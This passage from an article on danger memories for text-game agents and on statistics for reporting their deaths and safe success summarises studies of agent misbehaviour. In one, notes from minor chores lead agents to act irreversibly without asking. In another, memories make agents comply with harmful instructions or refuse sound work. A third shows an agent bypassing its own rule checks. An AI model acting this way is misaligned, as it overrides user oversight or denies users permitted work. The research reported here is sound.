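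The layout also stays the same between rounds, so the learned rules may not transfer to other layouts. Entering the box's cell from the north is dangerous because it pushes the box south into a corner, where it gets stuck. In a grid with open floor south of the box and a corner to its east, the same rule would forbid a harmless push south and allow a harmful push east.

### Why a character dies despite the memory

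When a character with a danger memory dies, the log should let the designer work out why. The simplest explanation is that the memory contained nothing about the danger, either because the agent had never met it before or because the harness discarded the evidence. Agent Workflow Memory, one of the methods in *Learn2Play Bench*, stores procedures from successful episodes and ignores failed ones, so it can record a safe route but not what killed the character. Averaged over three models and all 20 games, it scored 34.6, compared with 33.0 for no memory and 44.5 for full histories.

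An agent may also have a relevant record and not use it when making a decision. Singh and colleagues examined this in chess, Go and Hex, where a strong program can identify bad moves. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge whether the agent had a relevant note or tool at each move and whether it used one. In chess, GPT-5.6 Luna ignored its library of notes and tools in about 98% of the moves where it had something relevant. The models that relied on their libraries most, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 2 to 6% of such moves.

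Those models were using a relevant note or tool when they made 83 to 99% of their remaining mistakes in chess. Better retrieval would help Luna but do little for Fable 5. A language model made these judgements, and they show only an association, but the method would suit text games. For each death, a designer can check whether a record of the danger existed, whether it was in the prompt and whether the agent acted on it.

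An agent can keep adding rules without following them. GPT-5.5 kept losing material at chess by capturing a pawn with its knight too early. Over 20 rounds it added more and more notes and code checks to prevent this. But its code played moves from a prepared opening list before running any checks, and in round 20 it made the same capture and lost. In a text game, a routine such as "explore" could bypass a warning about the cellar in the same way if it sends commands straight to the game.

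### Rules that don't select an action

Even when an agent consults a correct record, the record may be too vague to guide its next action. In *Zork*, "Be careful in the dark" is true but doesn't help the model choose between "down" and "take lantern", whereas "Turn on the lantern before going down" does.

Epoch AI's work on Earthborne Rangers provides some evidence that the specificity of advice matters. Models given a guide with all the tactical and strategic advice that one experienced player could think of completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. According to a later note, a revised guide with more specific, step-by-step instructions had a larger effect. The note doesn't include the size of that effect, and the revision may also have improved the advice in other ways.

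Some rules are specific enough for an agent to check each action but not to make a safe plan. In one game in *Learn2Play Bench*, the agent assigns guests to rooms at an inn and has to work out which combinations are forbidden. Opus 5 recorded the rules correctly but then gave each guest the first allowed room, which left no safe room for the last guest. In the next episode, it noted that it had to keep some rooms free. A lantern can pose the same problem when each command that uses the battery is harmless alone but together they leave too little light for the way back.

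In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) measured whether experience changed the decisions of people and language-model agents playing three board-style games, including a small version of Othello. Beginners at Othello tend to choose the move that flips the most discs, which is often a mistake. Guo and colleagues looked only at positions where such a tempting move is clearly worse than the best alternative, and counted how often the player chose something better than it. People shifted fairly steadily towards better moves, while the agents' gains were often noisy and short-lived.

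A text-game version would collect positions in which the quickest command towards the goal is dangerous:

avoidance rate = positions where the agent chooses a safer command / all such positions

If the rate is the same with and without a record, the record isn't changing the decision. This measure needs fewer episodes than a death rate, because the agent may face many such choices in one episode and survive several bad ones by luck.

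### Records that are out of date

A stale record is one that was once correct but no longer is. The nearest case in these studies comes from a *Learn2Play Bench* game in which the agent serves dishes to a king whose hidden tastes stay the same while the menu changes between episodes. In one series, GPT-5 Mini's notes described a policy of always serving the dish at the same position on the menu. The model followed this policy at all three banquets in episodes 2, 3 and 5, although the king had rejected some dishes from that position. Kimi K3 instead compared the dishes he had accepted, worked out that sourness didn't matter and went on to test temperature and saltiness.

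GPT-5 Mini remembered a position when the task required a property of the dish. An agent in a cave would make the same mistake if it remembered that the left-hand passage was safe but not that the lack of a breeze was the reason.

A designer can test whether outdated memories harm an agent by moving a hazard, such as a pit, between episodes without telling the agent. If the agent then dies in the pit's new position, it may have had no warning. But if the agent ignored a breeze, which signals a nearby pit, because its map showed the room as safe, the memory caused the death. Detours around the pit's old position also harm the agent, since they use up light and food.

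### Lessons applied too widely

An agent can also draw a lesson that is too broad for the evidence. In a *Learn2Play Bench* game about making gems, one agent used Claude Opus 5 and a method that rewrites its instructions between episodes. It tried one combination of two better gems, which failed, and its new instructions ruled out every combination of that kind, including one that would have worked. It scored 83 of a possible 791 raw points in each of the last three episodes. An agent that permanently avoids *Zork*'s cellar after one death there makes the same mistake. Death rates can't reveal this mistake because the over-cautious agent survives.

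The opposite error is more dangerous. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Memory Trap* that lessons from harmless situations can make agents reckless elsewhere. Their tasks cover coding, everyday errands and giving feedback on someone's work rather than games, but the mechanism could apply to any agent that keeps notes.

In the most relevant experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. The user told it not to keep asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote a note about this. In a new session, it received the note and a simulated high-stakes task in which it should have asked the user or run a check before doing something irreversible. Without the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without doing either in fewer than 1% of episodes. With the note, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending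 on the type of task.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways the lesson can become too broad. The agent may leave a condition out of its note, or it may record the condition and later ignore it. Suppose a character has gone down to *Zork*'s cellar safely with a lit lantern, and the agent notes only that the cellar is safe. An agent that follows this note exactly will walk into danger whenever the character arrives without a light. If the note mentions the lantern and the agent still goes down without it, the mistake is in how the agent used the note.

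In the experiments, a model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. Agents that received the raw transcript of the chore instead of a note still acted without the check in 10 to 60% of episodes, even though nothing had been lost in writing. Keeping full histories reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ratings of how broad a note was didn't consistently predict how unsafe the agent became, so reading through a danger memory can't replace testing the agent that uses it.

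Memory can make agents too cautious in the same way. After conversations with users who had suffered from careless feedback, agents wrote notes about being rigorous, and Opus 4.7 then found flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. In a game, a few deaths in rooms with a breeze could lead an agent to assume that every room has a pit.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar trade-off in web and household tasks, which are not games either. They gave agents a memory of harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 39.0% of the harmful household instructions, up from 30.1% without the memory, apparently because the memory was full of examples of completing tasks. Adding examples of refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse harmless requests. Most records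 of successful text-game episodes also show an agent continuing rather than stopping, so a designer who adds them to a danger memory should check that the agent still stops when it should.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the longer prompt caused the rise in harmful compliance. In one web test, GPT-4o complied with 37% of harmful requests without stored experience, 51% with it, and 38% with extra instructions of the same length instead. The rise therefore came from the content of the memory. A test of a danger memory needs the same control, because a long block of warnings could make an agent more careful, or more confused, whatever the warnings are about.

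### Removing one record at a time

Deleting a single record from an agent's memory can show whether that record prevented a mistake, which comparing whole memories can't. Singh and colleagues give an example from chess. GPT-5.6 Sol made a bad queen move early in one game and added that exact position and move to its chess program's list of things to avoid. Two rounds later, the same position came up and the program played a better move. When the researchers deleted the entry, the program went back to the queen move, which shows that the entry had prevented the mistake. However, the entry can only help when exactly that position recurs.

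In Jericho, a designer could do the same for *Zork*'s cellar. The harness would reload the living room with the trap door open and the lantern on the trophy case, then run the agent perhaps 20 times each with the record, without it, and with unrelated text of the same length. If the agent takes the lantern equally often in all three conditions, the record makes no difference, and the model probably already knew about the grue. To see whether the record conveys a general rule or only a warning about one place, the designer could repeat the test at the foot of the attic stairs. The designer could then return to the trap door with the lantern already lit, in which case the agent should go down without hesitating.

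## Measuring and reporting safe play

Running the agent twenty times at the trap door produces a few counts, which the designer still has to interpret. For example, two agents might each play 100 caves. Agent A wins 60 times and dies 40 times. Agent B wins 55 times, dies 10 times and leaves the cave 35 times. A has the higher success rate, but it also has the higher death rate.

Some of each gap could be chance. *BekchiAI* (2026), which describes a tool for testing language-model agents, uses the Wilson interval because it works well with small samples. If a share p of n episodes ended in death, the interval is

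(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 60% (50–69%) | 55% (45–64%) |
| Died | 40% (31–50%) | 10% (6–17%) |
| Left | 0% (0–4%) | 35% (26–45%) |

The 95% confidence interval for A's 5-point lead in wins runs from about −9 to 19 points, so the agents may be equally good at winning. The interval for B's 30-point lead in survival runs from 19 to 41 points, so B almost certainly survives more often.

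B is still not the better choice for everyone. If a win is worth 100 points, leaving is worth 0 and a death subtracts K, A averages 60 − 0.4K points and B averages 55 − 0.1K, so A is better if K is below about 17. A designer with a 5% limit on deaths should reject both agents, because even the lower end of B's interval is slightly above 5%.

### No deaths in 25 runs

An agent that survives every test may still have a substantial death rate. If its true rate is p, it gets through 25 independent runs alive with probability (1 − p)²⁵. This equals 5% when

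p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11

so 25 runs without a death are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 11%. (The Wilson interval gives an upper end of 13%, because it splits the 5% between its two ends.)

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's death rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a death, or 93 runs with one death. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 runs without a death. At the prices Cupiał and colleagues report for GPT-5 in NetHack, 59 games cost about $380 with their ready-made skills and about $3,000 with single keystrokes. A designer who can't afford enough runs should publish the confidence interval for the death rate and not call the agent safe.

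### Deaths, steps and unfinished runs

For N episodes, let dᵢ be 1 if episode i ended in death and 0 otherwise, and let Tᵢ be its number of steps. Then

death rate = Σdᵢ / N

deaths per 1,000 steps = 1,000 × Σdᵢ / ΣTᵢ

The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) uses a formula of the same form as the second one to measure how often a human supervisor has to step in.

The death rate does not account for how long the character was at risk. Deaths per 1,000 steps corrects for that, but an agent can lower it by repeatedly typing "look" in a safe room. The two measures can also rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that dies in every episode, always after 1,000 steps, has 1 death per 1,000 steps, while an agent that dies in 10% of its 20-step episodes has 5 deaths per 1,000 steps.

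Averaging per-episode death rates gives short episodes far too much weight. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey about robots, defines a collision rate this way, dividing each episode's collisions by its length and then averaging over episodes. If one character dies on step 10 and another survives for 990 steps, this method gives 50 deaths per 1,000 steps. Dividing total deaths by total steps gives the correct rate of 1 per 1,000.

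A report also has to define a step, because one of Cupiał and colleagues' skills can issue many keystrokes. An agent that uses skills could have more deaths per 1,000 decisions than one that uses keystrokes, but fewer per 1,000 keystrokes.

A survival curve gives the share of characters still alive after each turn, which shows when deaths happen. Runs that stop early are hard to account for. Singh and colleagues limited their NetHack games to 50,000 actions and two hours of active play, so a slow model could run out of time at an earlier turn than a fast one. In their board games, they counted an unfinished game as a loss. That rule is reasonable in chess, but in a safety test it would record a timeout as a death.

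The usual solution, which comes from medical statistics, is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

S(t) = Π (1 − kⱼ / nⱼ), multiplied over all turns j up to t

where kⱼ is the number of deaths on turn j and nⱼ is the number of episodes still running just before it. For example, ten characters start. Two die on turn 50, four runs hit the time limit on turn 100, two more characters die on turn 150, and the last two reach turn 200. The estimated chance of surviving to turn 200 is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 2/4) = 40%. Counting the four stopped runs as survivals would give 60%, counting them as deaths 20%, and leaving them out 33%.

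The estimate assumes that characters in the stopped runs would have faced the same risks as those in the other runs. This is plausible if a server failure stopped the runs, but less so if the harness stops agents that make no progress, because an agent walking in circles on the first level may be in little danger.

Exits and wins need different treatment because they end the danger for good. Suppose all 35 of B's exits came on turn 20 and all 10 deaths on turn 40, before any wins. Treating the exits as unfinished runs gives a 10/65 chance of death by turn 40, or 15%, though only 10% of the characters died. For these cases, the designer can plot the share of all episodes that have ended in death by turn t:

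F(t) = Σ (share of episodes still in play before turn j) × kⱼ / nⱼ, added over all turns j up to t

In the example, this gives 0.65 × 10/65 = 10%.

### Failures that a death count misses

A designer can count rule violations per episode or per step:

share of episodes with a violation = Σvᵢ / N

violations per step = ΣVᵢ / ΣTᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the number of violations in episode i, and vᵢ is 1 if there was at least one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), another survey, recommends reporting both levels, because agents often go wrong in intermediate steps. An agent that steals ten times in one episode has the same rate per step as an agent that steals once in each of ten episodes, but the second agent steals in ten times as many episodes.

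Neither formula distinguishes a theft from a murder. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) notes that benchmarks based on the driving simulator CARLA often count each type of infraction separately, such as collisions and running red lights. A text game can do the same, though any count will omit violations of rules that nobody wrote down.

A guard can also bring the count to zero even while the model keeps proposing forbidden commands. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) counts how often a model's first proposal breaks a game's rules. Counting blocked proposals in the same way would show what the agent might do if the guard failed.

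For dead ends, the measure is

dead-end rate = episodes in which the character entered a dead end / N

The accuracy of a count of dead ends, states from which the game can no longer be won, depends on how they are detected. A solver can check whether a small box-pushing puzzle is still winnable, but in *Zork* the designer may have to rely on a list of known mistakes, and entering a dead end missing from that list counts as safe play. An agent that dies or leaves early also has less time to enter a dead end.

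An agent with a danger memory should not keep dying of the same thing:

repeat rate = deaths from a known cause / later encounters with that cause

Suppose a character dies in the dark once, then comes to dark rooms 20 times in later episodes and dies there twice. The repeat rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%. If the character never died of anything else in those episodes, dividing by all later deaths instead would give 100% and make a fairly careful agent look very unsafe.

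The repeat rate depends on how broadly the designer defines a cause. A first death in the cellar and a second in another dark room have the same cause if it is defined as "walked in the dark", but not if it is defined as "walked in the dark cellar". An agent that avoids every dark room has no encounters and therefore no repeat rate, so the report should include the number of encounters.

### Safe success and over-caution

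*The Verifier Tax* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, separates successes with and without violations. If sᵢ is 1 when episode i reaches the goal, then

safe success rate = Σ sᵢ(1 − vᵢ) / N

unsafe success rate = Σ sᵢvᵢ / N

The safe success rate treats all failures alike. If neither agent in the cave broke a rule while winning, A scores 60% and B scores 55%, so A leads despite its 40 deaths. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, also reports episodes that were safe but incomplete:

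safe but incomplete = share of episodes without a violation − safe success rate

If a death counts as a violation, this is 60 − 60 = 0% for A and 90 − 55 = 35% for B. *AeroCopilotBench* also has a stricter measure, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds safely in all three runs. An agent with an 80% chance of safe success in each independent run would succeed safely in all three 51% of the time.

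B's 35 exits may have been sensible or timid. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for agents in simulated physical settings, warns that an agent which simply rejects its tasks can score high on safety, and it measures effectiveness separately on tasks with safe instructions. The equivalent for a cave is

over-caution rate = episodes abandoned despite an acceptable route to the goal / episodes with an acceptable route

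If all 100 caves had an acceptable route, B's rate is 35%. If only 70 did, and B left all of the other 30, then it gave up on 5 of the 70, and its rate is 7%. If A played the same caves, it looks worse in this second case, because it never left and so took an unacceptable risk in each of the 30.

Whether a route is acceptable depends on the evidence the agent had. An agent that leaves because of a 31% risk is not over-cautious under a 5% limit, even if the room turns out to be empty. The formula also misses agents that stay but use up lamp oil on needless checks, so the report should include the average number of steps per win.

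If the harness has a guard, another useful figure from *The Verifier Tax* is the recovery rate, the share of episodes with at least one intervention that still succeed. A low rate may mean that the guard blocks commands without helping the agent find better ones, or only that it intervenes in harder episodes.

### Deaths hidden in published scores

Researchers often combine success, speed and survival in a single score. In LLM-Cave, Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 a higher average score than Claude 3.5 (81.31 versus 80.37), even though Claude 3.5 found the gold more often (in 78% of runs versus 74%). Since deaths lose points, R1 may have died less often.

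The results don't support that conclusion. With 150 runs per model, the 95% margins are about ±6.5 points for the gap in score and ±10 percentage points for the gap in success rate, so both gaps could easily be due to chance. Even if the score gap is real, extra deaths may not explain it. The models killed the Wumpus equally often. Excluding points for gold and kills, R1 lost about 11.4 points per run to moves and deaths combined, and Claude 3.5 lost about 14.4. Three extra moves per run would explain that difference as well as extra deaths would, and Li and colleagues don't report moves or deaths for these two models.

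Li and colleagues write that adding a critic substantially reduced deaths and other catastrophic failures, but they give no count. For GPT-4o-mini, the published averages imply that deaths lowered scores by an average of 13.9 points per run without the critic and 11.3 with it. A death deducts at most 30 points, and there can't be more deaths than failures, so the death rate was between 46% and 56% without the critic and between 38% and 49% with it. These ranges overlap, so the critic may not have reduced deaths.

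BALROG's progress measure for NetHack doesn't account for death, so a beginner who digs straight down to level 11 and dies there scores higher than an equally inexperienced player who is alive on level 3.

A score of zero is ambiguous too. A character that is alive on the first level, one that died there and one that climbed the stairs out of the dungeon can all score 0. Paglieri and colleagues (2024) reported that seven of the thirteen text-only models scored exactly 0 in NetHack. They examined the games and found that some characters died of overeating although the prompt advised against it, which the progress score could not have shown.

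### Scoring the decision

Scoring an agent's decisions as well as its deaths removes some of the effect of luck on the results, and can show whether the agent misjudged the danger or acted against its own judgement.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, scored every decision in five small games with hidden information. These were two simple forms of poker, the card game Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, and Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's pieces. Their workshop paper covers three open-weight models of 12 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. Each decision went through four steps:

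1. The model chose an action.
2. In a separate call, it gave probabilities for what the opponent was hiding. This call received the same information but not the chosen action.
3. A program calculated the exact probabilities, assuming that the opponent played a near-perfect strategy, and measured the error in the stated belief.
4. The program worked out which actions would be best if the stated belief were true, and checked whether the model had chosen one of them.

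If b(x) is the stated probability of a hidden state x and μ(x) is the exact one, then

belief error = ½ × Σ |b(x) − μ(x)|

which is 0 if the two agree completely and 1 if they have nothing in common.

In the main runs, where the models had no memory of earlier hands, their average belief error was between 0.25 and 0.29. Calling every possibility equally likely would have given an error of about 0.35. But the models would have done better to keep their starting belief and ignore all evidence, which would have given an error of about 0.2.

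The models' actions were also only weakly related to their stated beliefs. They put 39 to 53% of their probability on actions that were best under those beliefs, compared with 36 to 38% for random choice. This was partly because models sometimes played the same action whatever they saw. In games and against opponents where a model did vary its play, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo fell 4 points below it.

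A mismatch doesn't prove that a model ignored what it believed. In the belief prompt, the model had to assume an opponent that nobody can exploit, but the action prompt described no opponent, so the model may have been answering different questions in the two calls. The stated belief may also differ from whatever guided the action. The models are small and none is a reasoning model, so the results are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

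The method should work better in a cave in one respect. Pits have no strategy, so the exact probabilities follow from the rules alone. In the two-breeze position with exactly two pits, the risk in room (1,3) is about 15%, so an agent with a 5% limit for the step should leave. Four agents might do the following:

| Stated risk in (1,3) | Action | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Leaves | Right belief, and the action follows from it |
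| 15% | Enters | Right belief, but the action goes against it |
| 2% | Enters | Wrong belief, and the action follows from it |
| 2% | Leaves | Wrong belief, and the action goes against it |

A death count can't distinguish the first agent from the last, because both leave. It also can't distinguish between the two that enter, though they need different remedies. A guard that compares an agent's stated risk with the limit would stop the one whose stated risk was 15%, but not the one whose stated risk was 2%, which needs better inference.

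The belief error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so it is not enough on its own for hazard games. If the true risk is 15%, an agent that estimates 50% has a larger error (0.35) than one that estimates 2% (0.13), but the first agent leaves and the second may die. A designer should therefore also count how often the stated risk is on the wrong side of the limit.

Designers of a cave test should copy two precautions that Kingston and colleagues took. They reported the chance level beside each agreement figure, and when neither the model's action nor its stated belief changed with the situation, they withheld the belief score and explained why. An agent that always leaves will look perfectly consistent if every test position is dangerous, so the test should also include positions where going in is the right choice.

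A designer cannot get the exact probabilities in *Zork*, but can still ask the agent to state its belief and check whether its action follows from that belief.

### A reporting checklist

*AI Agent Systems* advises researchers who test agents in physical systems to publish their assumptions and resource limits along with the incidents. For a hazardous text game, a report should include:

- The model's exact version, its reasoning setting and its temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. When Kingston and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.2, the number of test conditions in which a model never varied its action fell from 16 to 5, out of 46.
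- The harness, including the full prompt, the available actions, any guard, the response to invalid commands, and whether the agent can undo a death. OLMo ignored the situation in all its Kuhn poker decisions in the main runs, but in at most 37% of them in an earlier collection with a different version of the prompt.
- The memory condition, meaning what the agent kept from earlier turns and episodes, how many deaths it took to collect, and whether the layout stayed the same.
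- The seeds, with the number of different layouts and the number of runs on each. At temperature 0, a model may repeat nearly the same game every time, as happened to Kingston and colleagues in the two games without cards dealt at random or dice. Twenty-five such runs are not 25 independent tests, and the 11% bound doesn't apply to them.
- The step limit, the definition of a step, and the number of episodes that ended in death, success, exit, the limit or a technical failure. Singh and colleagues' description of their NetHack set-up is a good model. It lists the starting character (a dwarvish Valkyrie), the number of games per round, and the limits on actions and time.
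- The cause of each death, the decision that made it unavoidable, whether the model or the harness issued the command, and whether a warning was in the prompt.
- The cost per episode in money, model calls, and input and output tokens. *The Verifier Tax* counts model calls separately from game turns, because a guard that rejects a command adds calls without advancing the game.
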